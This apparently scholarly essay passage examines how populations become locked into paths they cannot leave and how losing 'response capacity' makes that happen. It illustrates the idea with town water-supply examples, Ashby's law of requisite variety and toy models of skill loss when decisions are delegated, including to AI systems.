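# Lock-in without intent: how a population can lose the ability to change course

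## What it means for a society's path to be locked in

A society is locked in when its long-run course has become very hard to alter. This can happen even without a ruler who wants it or a plan to bring it about. For example, farmers in a valley might grow several hardy grains on rainfall alone until one household sinks a well and plants a thirstier crop that sells for more. The neighbours follow, partly for the money and partly because traders stop coming for the old grains. Forty years later, everyone irrigates, the well water leaves salt in the soil, and the harvest shrinks a little each year. Each step made sense for the household that took it, and nobody chose or enforces the result. But the valley cannot return to its old way of farming without outside help, because the old seed has rotted, the people who knew how to farm without wells have died, and every household owes money on its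 pumps.

The farmers are the *population* in this example: the people who live on the path and who would have to be the ones to change it. A population can be a village, a country or the whole of humanity. Its *trajectory* is the course that its main features (values, institutions, the distribution of power) take over time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, describes two ways of drawing one. We can treat a society's situation at any moment as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as technological capacity, coordination and wisdom, so that its history traces a path through that space. Or we can follow a single quantity. Ord follows value. He writes v(t) for the value that humanity realises at time t, so that the value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

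V = ∫ v(t) dt (from t = 0 to t = τ) = v̄ · τ

Here τ is how long humanity lasts and v̄ is the average of v(t) over that time. The sum makes sense only if we can assign value to dates and add it up, which excludes some ethical views, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. The many-dimensional picture is more useful for asking whether a society can still change course, and the curve is more useful for asking how much it loses if it can't.

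### What steers a trajectory

The price of grain was the main force moving the valley along its path. The grain market worked as an *optimizer*, which here means any agent or process that steers outcomes towards some measure. Rulers, firms, markets, natural selection and algorithms are all optimizers in this sense. The market steered land towards whatever earned most per season, without taking salt into account.

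An optimizer therefore need not intend anything. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what separates optimization from other physical processes, describes an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a small set of target arrangements, even when something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a steep valley fits this description because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it. So does a tree. If we strip its leaves or saw off a branch, it keeps growing towards its full size, and it can put up a new trunk even after we cut it at the base. No part of the tree contains a plan of the finished tree. The essay recommends dropping the word "optimizer" and talking only about whole systems, because a tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The same seems true of grain markets, where no single component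 does the steering. "Optimizer" is still a convenient label for whatever pushes a system towards its target, as long as readers don't take it to imply a mind.

The idea that social arrangements can arise without anyone designing them is much older than the vocabulary of lock-in. In the eighteenth century, Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design".

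### Path dependence and lock-in

The essay uses moving billiard balls as its example of a system that does not optimize. If someone moves one ball a few inches while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else, with no tendency to return to the arrangement they were heading for. This is a fair illustration of *path dependence*, which means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. The term comes from economics. In *Path dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert defines it as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes, rather than simply on current conditions. He adds that choices made under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions have changed. For example, people in the valley may have dug the first well because of one good year for the new crop.

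David gives a more technical version in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, where he describes path-dependent processes as non-ergodic. If an ergodic process runs for long enough, the chance of finding it in any given state is the same whatever happened early on. In a non-ergodic process, early events permanently affect those long-run chances. David also points out that path-dependent models differ a good deal in how predictable they are and in whether they produce lock-in at all, so a process can depend on its past and still keep changing.

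The most careful definition of lock-in comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that artificial general intelligence would make extremely durable institutions feasible. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. If ten forms of government each had a one-in-ten chance of being the lasting one, and after a war two of them share 98 per cent of the probability, then the form of government has largely locked in, although nobody can yet tell which of the two it will be.

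Finnveden and colleagues judge how uncertain a society's future is by what an imaginary observer would predict. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but still has to treat things like the weather as random. If they used our own predictions instead, a society could become locked in just because someone learned more about it. Using the observer's prediction also lets them say, without contradiction, that an institution is 50 per cent likely to be very stable, because we don't know which prediction the observer would make.

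They also define a narrower event, *global value lock-in*. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of these, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it. To count, the lock-in must last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good humanity's long-run future is.

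Other writers define lock-in by persistence. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, calls a feature locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, over a long interval. The Great Wall of China qualifies, even though it has lost some bricks. Persistence is easy to measure, but this definition includes many things that don't affect anyone's future, which the group sets aside as "neutral". The philosopher William MacAskill also objects, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that a strict standard of persistence would leave out a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, where the range of futures is narrow even though nothing stays constant. It would also leave out turning points. If either the United States or China became the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, the system of government might change many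 times in either case, but which country had won could still make a lasting difference to how good the future is.

MacAskill also criticises the most intuitive definition, that a locked-in state is one a society cannot leave. He thinks it misses some central cases. For example, a group might hold all the power, shape society to its liking, and carry on doing so indefinitely. Its members could change their minds and alter everything, but they won't. Finnveden and colleagues had a related worry about the wording in Ord's *The precipice* (2020), on which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". They point out that applying it requires saying who is supposed to be able to make the change, which can be difficult, such as when the relevant beings were designed to dislike changing.

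MacAskill regards the definition by Finnveden and colleagues as the best available, and notes that it makes lock-in just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two. He therefore prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, for which he sets three conditions. The effect must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily have failed to occur. It must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future. A sneeze that altered which children were born ever after would be contingent and lasting, but it would fail the last condition because nobody could say whether it had made the future better or worse. The ruined valley fails on persistence, because two bad centuries in one place are negligible on this scale. MacAskill sets such strict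 conditions because he is answering people who think that the effects of anything we do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually fade.

Defining lock-in by probability obscures some distinctions, though. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not separate a rash decision to fix one's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind. It also does not separate a population that could change course but doesn't want to from one that wants to but can't, since both may face equally narrow futures. That difference matters to anyone hoping to prevent such a future, because argument might still persuade the unwilling but would not help the farmers in the valley, who already agree that they should stop irrigating.

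### Four things people mean by "irreversible"

Some changes, such as the extinction of a people, are *physically impossible to undo*. Finnveden and colleagues list human extinction as a lock-in event. Another of their examples is a future in which many independent groups send waves of settlers into space in different directions, which makes coordination among all of them permanently impossible. Even in these cases, one has to specify what cannot be undone. Human extinction might not end civilisation permanently, because MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth.

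Other changes are *too costly to undo*. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. If another layout were better, any typist could learn it and any factory could produce it, but typists, employers and manufacturers would all have to switch at roughly the same time, and whoever switched first would bear the expense alone. *Path Dependence* (Puffert, 2024) lists coordination costs of this kind among the sources of path dependence, along with irreversible investments and increasing returns. A path that is too expensive to leave in one decade may become affordable to leave in the next as wealth and technology change.

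A change can also be *possible to undo, but improbable*. A dictator could restore the free press tomorrow by signing an order, but almost certainly never will, even though no law of nature or shortage of money prevents it. MacAskill argued that the intuitive definition misses this case. Knowing that a change could be reversed is therefore little reassurance.

Finally, there are paths that a population can leave *only with outside help*. The valley would recover if a neighbouring valley sent seed and somebody who knew how to plant it. As Finnveden and colleagues recount, Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and Japan, which had almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its isolation, took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The fleet did not come to help Japan, but it was still an outside push. These cases show that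 much of the past instability of regimes came from having neighbours, though they don't prove that change could never have come from within. A highly unified world would have no neighbours, except possibly alien civilisations, so humanity as a whole would have almost no chance of leaving such a path.

A single path can pass through several of these conditions. In its tenth year of irrigation, the valley could have gone back by giving up a season or two of income. By the fortieth, the seed and the skills were gone, and it needed a neighbour to supply them. If the salt eventually ruins the soil for good, a neighbour won't be able to help either. Tracking only the probability of recovery would show a decline but miss these changes in what recovery requires and whether it is possible at all.

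### Catastrophe with civilisation intact

Lock-in matters for the long-term future largely because it could be an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects his remarks on the definition, several of which bear on lock-in. The destruction can be nearly complete, so a case with a remote chance of recovery still counts. It can also be slow. Ord's central concern about climate change is that actions now may all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return rather than to the arrival of the harm. The destruction also doesn't have to look like a catastrophe while it is happening. Ord compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers that day, but the decision may have fixed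 a terrible outcome for the child.

Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Those futures might contain no humans (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). A dystopia might last because a few people enforce it, because people mistakenly want it, or because nobody wants it but nobody can coordinate a way out. In the formula above, extinction shortens τ, while a lasting dystopia can lower v̄ without shortening τ, so someone watching only for collapse would miss it. Because the formula multiplies the two, a million years at a hundredth of the attainable value is worth no more than ten thousand years at full value.

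"Potential", however, is ambiguous and raises the same problem as "cannot leave". A society whose rulers could make it flourish but never will has arguably kept its potential, though that potential is no longer worth anything. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define such catastrophes by loss of expected value instead. That definition would include this society, because it depends on how good the future is likely to be. The choice of definition matters less for societies that have lost the ability to change course, since they have little potential or expected value.

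Lock-in is not necessarily bad. David shows that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Similarly, we can't tell from how hard it is for a society to leave a path whether anyone should want to leave it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictably true for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever locking in. But people may be poor judges of which of their values deserve this. If an earlier age had fixed its values permanently, it might have fixed slavery among them. Formation Research therefore looks for candidates that keep other things open to revision, such as a rule against ever banning criticism. Finnveden and colleagues similarly describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse,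 such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

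## Response capacity: noticing, devising, agreeing and acting

*Response capacity* is a population's ability to notice that a path is bad, devise alternatives, agree on one and carry it out. A constitution that leaves everything open to votes and moral reflection is of little use to people who can't tell that something has gone wrong or can't carry out what they vote for. The farmers in the valley, for example, were legally free to go back to dry farming but had lost the means to do it. The term is specific to this reference, but older theories in cybernetics, history, political science and ecology describe much the same ability under other names, and each explains some parts of it better than others.

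Suppose a town of three thousand people drinks from a single well. Solvent from a metalworks has been seeping into the groundwater for years. The solvent has no taste, and it makes a small number of people ill long after they first drink it.

The town may fail to *notice* the problem. The doctor sees six cases of kidney disease in a decade and has no figures from other towns to compare them with, and the county has closed the laboratory that used to test the water. The town's money, engineers and well-run council don't help, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. Even if one retired chemist had worked it out, it wouldn't help much unless people who could act on it listened to her.

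Suppose the laboratory is still open and finds the solvent. The town may be unable to *devise* a remedy. For eighty years its waterworks has treated the water only for bacteria, by adding chlorine, which does not remove the solvent. Nobody in town knows what would remove it, or where else to look for clean water. In this case the town lacks *response generation*, the part of response capacity that consists of devising alternatives.

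Or an engineer may draw up two good plans, a filter at the well and a pipeline from a lake, and the town can't *agree*. The filter would raise water bills, which worries large families, and the pipeline would raise property taxes, which worries landowners. Each plan needs two-thirds of the vote and neither gets it, although almost every voter prefers either one to the polluted well. Finally, the town may vote for the pipeline but be unable to *act*, because no bank will lend it the money or the owner of the lake refuses to sell.

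Losing any one of the four is enough to stop the correction. If p₁ is the chance that the town notices the problem in time, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the chances that it manages each later step once it has managed the earlier ones, then the chance that it corrects its course is

p = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

A town with a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps succeeds only about 66 per cent of the time. If the chance at any step is zero, the town can't succeed, and a town that can almost never agree gains almost nothing by hiring a better engineer. Real towns don't go through the steps so neatly. A failed vote may send the engineer back to draw a third plan, and a filter salesman may be the one paying for the water test.

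A town can also leave a bad path without responding to it. If a developer runs a cheap pipeline past the town and the council switches to it to save money, people stop falling ill and nobody learns why. The town was lucky, and its escape is no evidence of how it would cope with its next problem.

### Having enough different responses

The waterworks that could only add chlorine had too few possible responses. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has a theorem about this problem. Ashby (1956) called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and introduced it with a game. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

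| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D plays 1 | b | a | c |
| D plays 2 | a | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win this game by playing β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3. Without γ, R loses whenever D plays 3. If R has only α, D decides the outcome every time.

The general result applies to tables in which no letter appears twice in the same column, so that a response never has the same result against two different disturbances. If such a table has r rows and c columns, R cannot keep the number of different outcomes below r/c. In Ashby's larger example, nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three outcomes. This is because each letter appears at most once in a column, and so at most three times in the whole table, which means that R needs at least three different letters to cover nine rows. To hold the outcome to a single value,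 R needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby also writes the law in logarithms, where V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities open to each:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response)

Ashby notes that no experiment or invention could overturn the law, because it is a theorem about how letters can fill a rectangle. For the same reason, it doesn't establish which real situations resemble the table. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a bacterium as a counterexample to the slogan that "only variety can destroy variety". The bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in quite complicated surroundings. Ashby allowed for some cases of this kind. If every outcome in a column appears k times, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log k. A tortoise's shell makes many different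 bites and blows almost harmless, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate defence against each. Similarly, a town whose well lies under a thick bed of clay can get by with a poor waterworks.

The law covers noticing as well as devising. R can pick the right column only because it sees D's move, and Ashby shows that R's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. For example, a waterworks might have twelve treatments but only one test, for bacteria. The test distinguishes only two conditions, so the staff can make informed use of only two treatments. But R is a single player, and Ashby assumes that someone has already settled what R should aim for. The game leaves out townspeople disagreeing over two plans, or having to work out for themselves that their situation is bad.

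Populations often respond to the same problem in very different ways. Toynbee's *A Study of History*, a comparative theory of how civilisations grow and break down, treats the life of a society as a series of problems that its members must try to solve. One example is the Greek city states after about 725 BC, when their populations were outgrowing what local farms could feed. Corinth and Chalcis sent people to colonies in Sicily, southern Italy and Thrace. Sparta conquered its nearest Greek neighbours, which led to repeated wars with them, and militarised its whole way of life to cope. Athens began to farm and manufacture for export, then gave political power to the new classes this economy created.

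Toynbee also thought that success with one problem could leave a society unfit to deal with the next. He called this the "nemesis of creativity", and a reviewer in Partisan Review (1944) explained it as a kind of over-specialisation, in which people become so committed to an old method that they obstruct anyone who proposes a new one. For example, staff at a waterworks that has used chlorine for eighty years could obstruct a colleague who proposes another way to disinfect the water.

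### From an idea to a working pipeline

A population can have good ideas and still fail to use them. Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*, asked whether poor countries could adapt to growing scarcities of cropland, water, forests and fish. By *ingenuity* he means ideas that people apply to practical problems, social as well as technical. The ideas don't have to be new or work well, because he counts them regardless of quality. A society's requirement for ingenuity is the least it needs to keep people as satisfied overall as they are now, despite the scarcity. Its supply is the ingenuity it delivers, which requires someone to work out a potential solution and then people to put it into practice. If the requirement persistently exceeds the supply, the society has an ingenuity gap. A wide gap suggests that the harm will last, but doesn't show that it is severe.

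The requirement depends on how far ahead people look. Trucks of bottled water could keep the town satisfied until spring, but keeping it satisfied for fifty years would take a new water source.

Homer-Dixon distinguishes technical ingenuity, such as a carbon filter, from social ingenuity, such as the water authority, voting rule and loan that get the filter installed. He regards social ingenuity as the precursor of the technical kind, because technical ingenuity depends on research organisations, markets and funding agencies, which people have to build and maintain. He uses the work of the economist Mancur Olson to explain why social ingenuity can fail just when it is needed. Small groups generally organise faster than large ones and pursue their interests more forcefully. When resources are scarce, they act to protect what they have, and may block the reform that would have relieved the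 scarcity. In the town, the forty landowners who would pay most for the pipeline can meet in one room, unlike the two thousand people who would benefit from it. This outcome isn't inevitable. Homer-Dixon cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that communities in Java shared the burden when cropland ran short.

Many economists expect a shortage to bring about its own remedy, since rising prices reward anyone who finds a substitute or a way to use less. Homer-Dixon accepts that this often happens, but replies that prices frequently leave out the damage. If nobody owns the groundwater, for example, nobody charges the metalworks for spoiling it. He also argues that demand for a better institution doesn't guarantee that anyone will supply it, and cites David Feeny's examples of societies that failed to adopt changes with clear net benefits. These are reasons to think that a gap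 could open, but Homer-Dixon acknowledges that he had no precise measure of ingenuity, and he left it to later research to find out whether the obstacles are significant in practice.

Toynbee traced failures of agreement to the relationship between leaders and followers. In his theory, a creative minority finds the answers and the majority adopts them by imitation, or *mimesis*. A civilisation breaks down when the minority loses its creative power, the majority stops imitating it, and the society loses its unity. On this view, a society first fails to devise responses and, as a result, then fails to agree. That order probably doesn't always hold, since our town had two good plans and still couldn't agree.

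Toynbee's account of what declines is more useful. He thought the natural abilities of people in failing societies were as good as their ancestors', but that a breakdown of their "social inheritance" left them no scope to use those abilities effectively. Response capacity also belongs to a population, and it can decline even when its members' abilities do not. Everyone in the town may be as clever as their grandparents were, even though the town can no longer do what it once could.

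Researchers who study how societies and ecosystems cope with shocks use the term *adaptive capacity*. *Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008), which models how too much or too little control can destroy this capacity, defines it as a living system's ability to adjust its responses to changing internal demands and external drivers. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, relates adaptive capacity in ecosystems to the diversity of genes, species and landscapes. In societies, it emphasises institutions that store knowledge and experience, keep problem-solving flexible, and balance power among interest groups. Stored knowledge helps people notice problems and devise remedies, and a balance of power makes it harder for a small group, such as forty landowners opposed to a pipeline, to veto a project.

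Adaptive capacity is broader than response capacity, since a forest can have it without anyone noticing or deciding anything. The Resilience Alliance describes systems with high adaptive capacity as better able to reorganise without significantly changing their crucial functions, and an oppressive regime that survives every crisis by adjusting its methods seems to fit that description. Response capacity, by contrast, belongs to the people living under the regime and depends on whether they could get rid of it.

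### Judging the ability before the outcome

Explaining failures by a lack of response capacity can be circular. If our only evidence that a town lacks this capacity is that it keeps drinking bad water, we can't use the lack to explain why it does. A critic in Partisan Review (1948) made a similar complaint about Toynbee. The critic argued that we have hardly begun to study the rise and decline of cultures scientifically unless we can define a successful response and say in advance which failures will be disastrous for a culture. Another critic in the same magazine (1955) objected that Toynbee chose his examples unsystematically, drawing on Goethe's *Faust* and the New Testament as well as the histories of nations.

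The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl debated Toynbee on BBC radio in 1948. Ensel recounts in *Debating Toynbee after the Holocaust* that Geyl came to see the *Study* as a work of prophecy, full of non sequiturs and far-fetched comparisons, that hardly qualified as history. Geyl believed in an open future that people shape by their choices, whereas Ensel describes the people in Toynbee's model as helpless in a world ruled by great historical processes. This description is hard to reconcile with the chapter in which Toynbee attacks deterministic theories of decline and insists that Western civilisation is not doomed. But that chapter doesn't answer Geyl's other criticisms of his method. Toynbee's work is a good source of hypotheses about how societies fail to respond, but weak evidence that such failures brought civilisations down.

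To avoid the same problem, we have to be able to check the four parts of response capacity before we know how things turn out. This is feasible in a town. An inspector could put a harmless tracer in the well to see whether the waterworks detects it, or ask the engineers how they would replace the well if it closed next month. Council records show how long contested decisions take, and a bank can say how much it would lend. A town might do well on all of these checks and still fail through bad luck. Nobody has comparable checks for a whole civilisation, so claims about its response capacity are much more speculative.

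### Welfare, willingness and bargaining power

People's present welfare is a poor guide to their response capacity. Ashby imagines choosing between two water-baths with thermostats. He tests each for a day against similar disturbances and buys the one whose temperature stays steadier. The disturbances have to be similar because a bath in a quiet room may stay at the right temperature even if its thermostat is broken. Likewise, a rich and healthy town that has not yet had a serious problem may be much worse at responding than a poor town that has just dealt with three.

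Being able to change is different from being willing to. Homer-Dixon counts willingness as part of a society's supply of ingenuity, which makes sense for his purposes, because an idea that people refuse to adopt won't relieve any scarcity. But the distinction matters here because argument can help people who are unwilling to change but not those who are unable to, as the case of the valley showed. A rough test is to imagine that most residents changed their minds tomorrow. If they would then fix the well, they were only unwilling.

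*Bargaining power* is the leverage people have because others need their cooperation. If the metalworks depends on local labour, a strike could cost its owner more than repairing the leaking tanks. Once he can bring in workers from elsewhere, the residents lose this leverage, even though they know as much about the solvent as before and can still agree on what to do.

Whether this reduces the town's response capacity depends on the remedy. The residents can dig a new well on common land without anyone's permission, but to stop the leak they need the owner's cooperation, which requires either something he wants or a court that can compel him. Bargaining power contributes to the ability to act, though legal authority or money can sometimes take its place. It doesn't help people notice a problem, devise a remedy or agree on one. Workers who could shut the plant in a day gain little from that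 power if nobody has connected the plant with the illness. A faction's bargaining power may also reduce the response capacity of the whole population, as it does when the landowners block the pipeline.

### Hard cases

Imagine a contented town that tests its water every month and knows the water contains a little solvent. The council has a plan for a filter and enough money to pay for it, but every year the residents vote to spend the money on the school instead. We might think this is a mistake, but the town has kept its response capacity because it can correct the mistake whenever it likes. Another town is just as contented because nobody has tested its water in thirty years, and it has lost the ability to notice contamination. Homer-Dixon measures the ingenuity gap against the population's current level of satisfaction, so he would find no gap in either town as long as people stayed satisfied.

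A harder case is a population that knows all the facts but can no longer be troubled by them, like the beings Finnveden and colleagues worried about, which are designed to dislike changing. If we say these beings have failed to notice that their path is bad, we are judging it by a standard other than their present attitudes, and anyone who thinks a society can be judged only by its own values will object. One reasonable approach is to ask whether any evidence or argument could still change their minds. If none could, they have lost the ability to notice in the sense that matters here, however good their instruments are. Awkwardly, a society that nobody could ever argue back into slavery would fail this test on that question, though few of us would call that a loss.

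The town split between the filter and the pipeline has also lost its response capacity, because it can't agree. Every resident understands the problem and could buy a filter for their own kitchen, but the town as a whole still can't repair its supply. How long the loss lasts depends on whether the town can fix how it makes decisions. Homer-Dixon remarks that a society "needs ingenuity to get ingenuity". If a simple majority can abolish the two-thirds rule, the town is stuck only until someone proposes doing so, but if abolishing the rule also takes two-thirds, it could be stuck for much longer.

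Another town relies on a guardian, a water engineer so competent that nobody else has had to think about the supply for decades. Ashby observes that a skilled provider may get through hard times without his family realising that anything unusual has happened. He regards this as typical of good regulation, which stops disturbances from reaching what it protects and so also blocks information about them. The better the engineer is, the less the residents learn about the dangers to their water.

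Ashby's distinction between a controller and a regulator helps to decide this case. The controller chooses the target and the regulator acts to meet it, so a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control over the outcome. If the council can set the engineer's goals, replace him when necessary and have an outsider check his work, he is part of the town's response capacity and probably increases it. If the council can do none of this, only the engineer has the capacity to respond, and the town depends on his remaining alive, competent and well-meaning, however good the water is. The same test applies when people hand skilled work over to AI systems.

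In the last case, everyone who knew how to sink a well has died, but their drawings and manuals survive in an archive. Homer-Dixon borrows the economist Paul Romer's distinction between designs and skills. A design, such as a blueprint, exists independently of whoever produced it, so many people can use it at once and it can still exist after they have all died. A skill belongs to one person and is lost when that person dies. A society without writing, such as Tasmania's before Europeans arrived, may lose both at once.

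This town has kept its designs but lost its skills, so it can't act until someone relearns them. It has also lost much of its ability to devise new responses because, as Romer argues, new ideas come mainly from trained people experimenting and making guesses. The old drawings won't contain a remedy for a pollutant that the well-builders had never heard of. For a familiar problem, the archive may be enough if someone can still understand the drawings and has time to practise. If relearning the craft takes two years, for example, the town needs to be able to afford bottled water for at least that long.

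## How losing response capacity makes a path irreversible

A town that relies on a skilled outsider keeps its response capacity as long as it can set the outsider's goals, check the work and find a replacement. It can lose these abilities without deciding to give them up. Suppose a flood wrecks the waterworks, and the county orders the town to let a regional company run the supply during the repairs. The company does the job well, and the town's own staff stop testing water and mending pumps. Some forget how, others retire, and the council sees no reason to train successors. When a pump fails two years later, the company's crew is the better choice, so the council gives the company the maintenance contract too, and the town's staff get even less practice. When the builders finish the repairs and the county's order lapses, the town is free to take back its waterworks, but nobody in town can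 run it.

The flood started this process but wasn't needed to keep it going. Without practice, the staff got worse at the work, which gave the council a good reason to depend on the company, and so the staff got even less practice.

### A toy model of delegation

A small model makes the threshold in this story visible. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real town. Let c be the population's capacity to make a certain kind of decision well, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be the share of those decisions that it delegates. Each year,

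c(next) = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − a)

Each period, a town's people keep nine-tenths of their capacity, c, and gain 0.1 times the share of decisions they still make themselves. If the share they delegate, a, stays fixed, c settles at 1 − a. Suppose the town delegates 20 per cent of its decisions while c is above 0.5, and 90 per cent otherwise. Capacity then settles at 0.8 if it starts above 0.5, and at 0.1 if it doesn't.

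The town's capacity starts at 0.8, and the county's order forces delegation up to 90 per cent. Capacity falls to 0.73 after one year, 0.67 after two, and about 0.51 after five. If the order ends then, the town goes back to delegating 20 per cent, and its capacity climbs towards 0.8 again. After a sixth year, however, capacity is about 0.47, and ending the order makes no difference. Under its own rule, the town keeps delegating 90 per cent, and its capacity falls towards 0.1.

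Tracking welfare may not reveal this in advance. Suppose a decision the town makes is worth c, while one the company makes is worth 1 at first and 0.01 more each year as the company improves. Before the flood, the average decision was worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. Delegating 90 per cent of decisions immediately raises the average to 0.98. The table compares a town whose order lasts five years with one whose order lasts six.

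| Years since the order began | Capacity (five-year order) | Average value of a decision (five-year order) | Capacity (six-year order) | Average value of a decision (six-year order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.10 |

In the town that loses its capacity, welfare rises every year. In the town that recovers, welfare drops by more than a third when people take their decisions back, and then takes about seventeen years to return to its pre-flood level. The six-year order therefore gives better results as long as the company stays competent and honest. But if the company went bankrupt in year twenty, the average decision would be worth 0.74 in the town that recovered and 0.19 in the town that lost its capacity.

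### Hysteresis

This is *hysteresis*, a kind of path dependence in which removing a cause doesn't necessarily undo its effect. For example, an iron nail can stay magnetised after we take the magnet away. In year seven, the two towns have the same company, the same rule and no order from the county, but one is heading for a capacity of 0.8 and the other for 0.1.

Undoing the effect takes a push in the opposite direction. If the company closed and the town had to make every decision itself, its capacity would rise from 0.1 to above 0.5 in six years, and the town would then stay on the better path even if a new company opened. So the model's result that the town never recovers means that it never recovers by following its own rule. Random shocks might also carry it back across the threshold, but how often that would happen over long periods is a separate question.

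Hysteresis can help a population as well as harm it. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) uses it to move a population off a bad technology. In the paper's model, investors divide their money between a wasteful technology and an efficient one, and each pays better the more people use it. If everyone uses the wasteful one, an investor who switches alone loses money. An authority can make investors more willing to try options that have paid less well, for example by taxing the returns on both technologies equally. As this willingness rises, the share invested in the wasteful technology falls gradually to 69 per cent, then drops to 15 per cent just past a critical value. The authority can then remove the tax without investors returning to the wasteful technology, and the remaining money moves to the efficient one too.

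A temporary measure can thus have a permanent good effect. But it requires an authority that knows which technology is better and can tax everybody, so a population that can no longer agree or act may be unable to use it.

### Assumptions that drive the result

The toy model has two resting points because of its delegation rule. If delegation instead rose evenly from 20 per cent at full capacity to 90 per cent at zero capacity, c would eventually settle at one-third from any starting point. That is a poor level, but the town would reach it with or without the flood. Past events can have a lasting effect in this model only if, over some range of capacity, losing 0.1 makes the town delegate more than an extra ten per cent of its decisions. The jump at 0.5 guarantees this, but it is also the most artificial part of the model.

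Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, get a similar result without assuming a jump. They model one learner who repeatedly chooses between doing a task and giving it to an AI system. The learner has skill θ and delegates a share p of the tasks, and the AI system has skill θₐ, all between 0 and 1. Up to a choice of time units, their equations are

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

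dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Practice raises skill and delegation erodes it, and Δ sets the strength of forgetting. The squares measure expected error, so the learner delegates more whenever the AI system makes smaller errors, at a speed set by κ. If delegation p is fixed, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), which equals the toy model's 1 − a when Δ is 1. If p adapts, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two learners who start close together but on opposite sides of it end up far apart.

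Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI system will eventually perform worse than they would have without it, even if they did better at first. They assume that someone who practises alone keeps improving towards perfection and so overtakes the system. If no amount of practice would make people as good as the system, their performance need never suffer while it works as intended, and they lose only the ability to correct it or manage without it.

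If the town lost 5 per cent of its capacity each year instead of 10, and gained half as much from practice, the order would have to last eleven years to push capacity below the threshold. Slower forgetting leaves more time to notice the decline, but it doesn't remove the lower resting point.

Enough deliberate practice can remove that resting point. In the toy model, a town that always keeps half of its decisions never falls to 0.5, but one that keeps 30 per cent still crosses that threshold, after nine years instead of six. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation of a hundred people using an AI system rated 0.9 on the paper's capability scale. Human capability settled at about 0.16 without intervention, 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks unaided, and 0.53 when they had to do two-fifths. The paper correctly describes the 0.31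 as preserving 92 per cent more capability than the baseline, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. Making the AI system unavailable a quarter of the time had a comparable effect, raising capability from 0.13 to 0.35 in a separate set of runs.

Outside teachers can bring a population back after it has crossed the threshold. If they added 0.05 to the town's capacity each year, it would climb from 0.1 to above 0.5 in sixteen years, and they could then leave. But this requires there to be an outside. It also assumes that learning is as easy for beginners as for experts, which Park and colleagues deny. In their model, H is human capability, D is the share delegated, and

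dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

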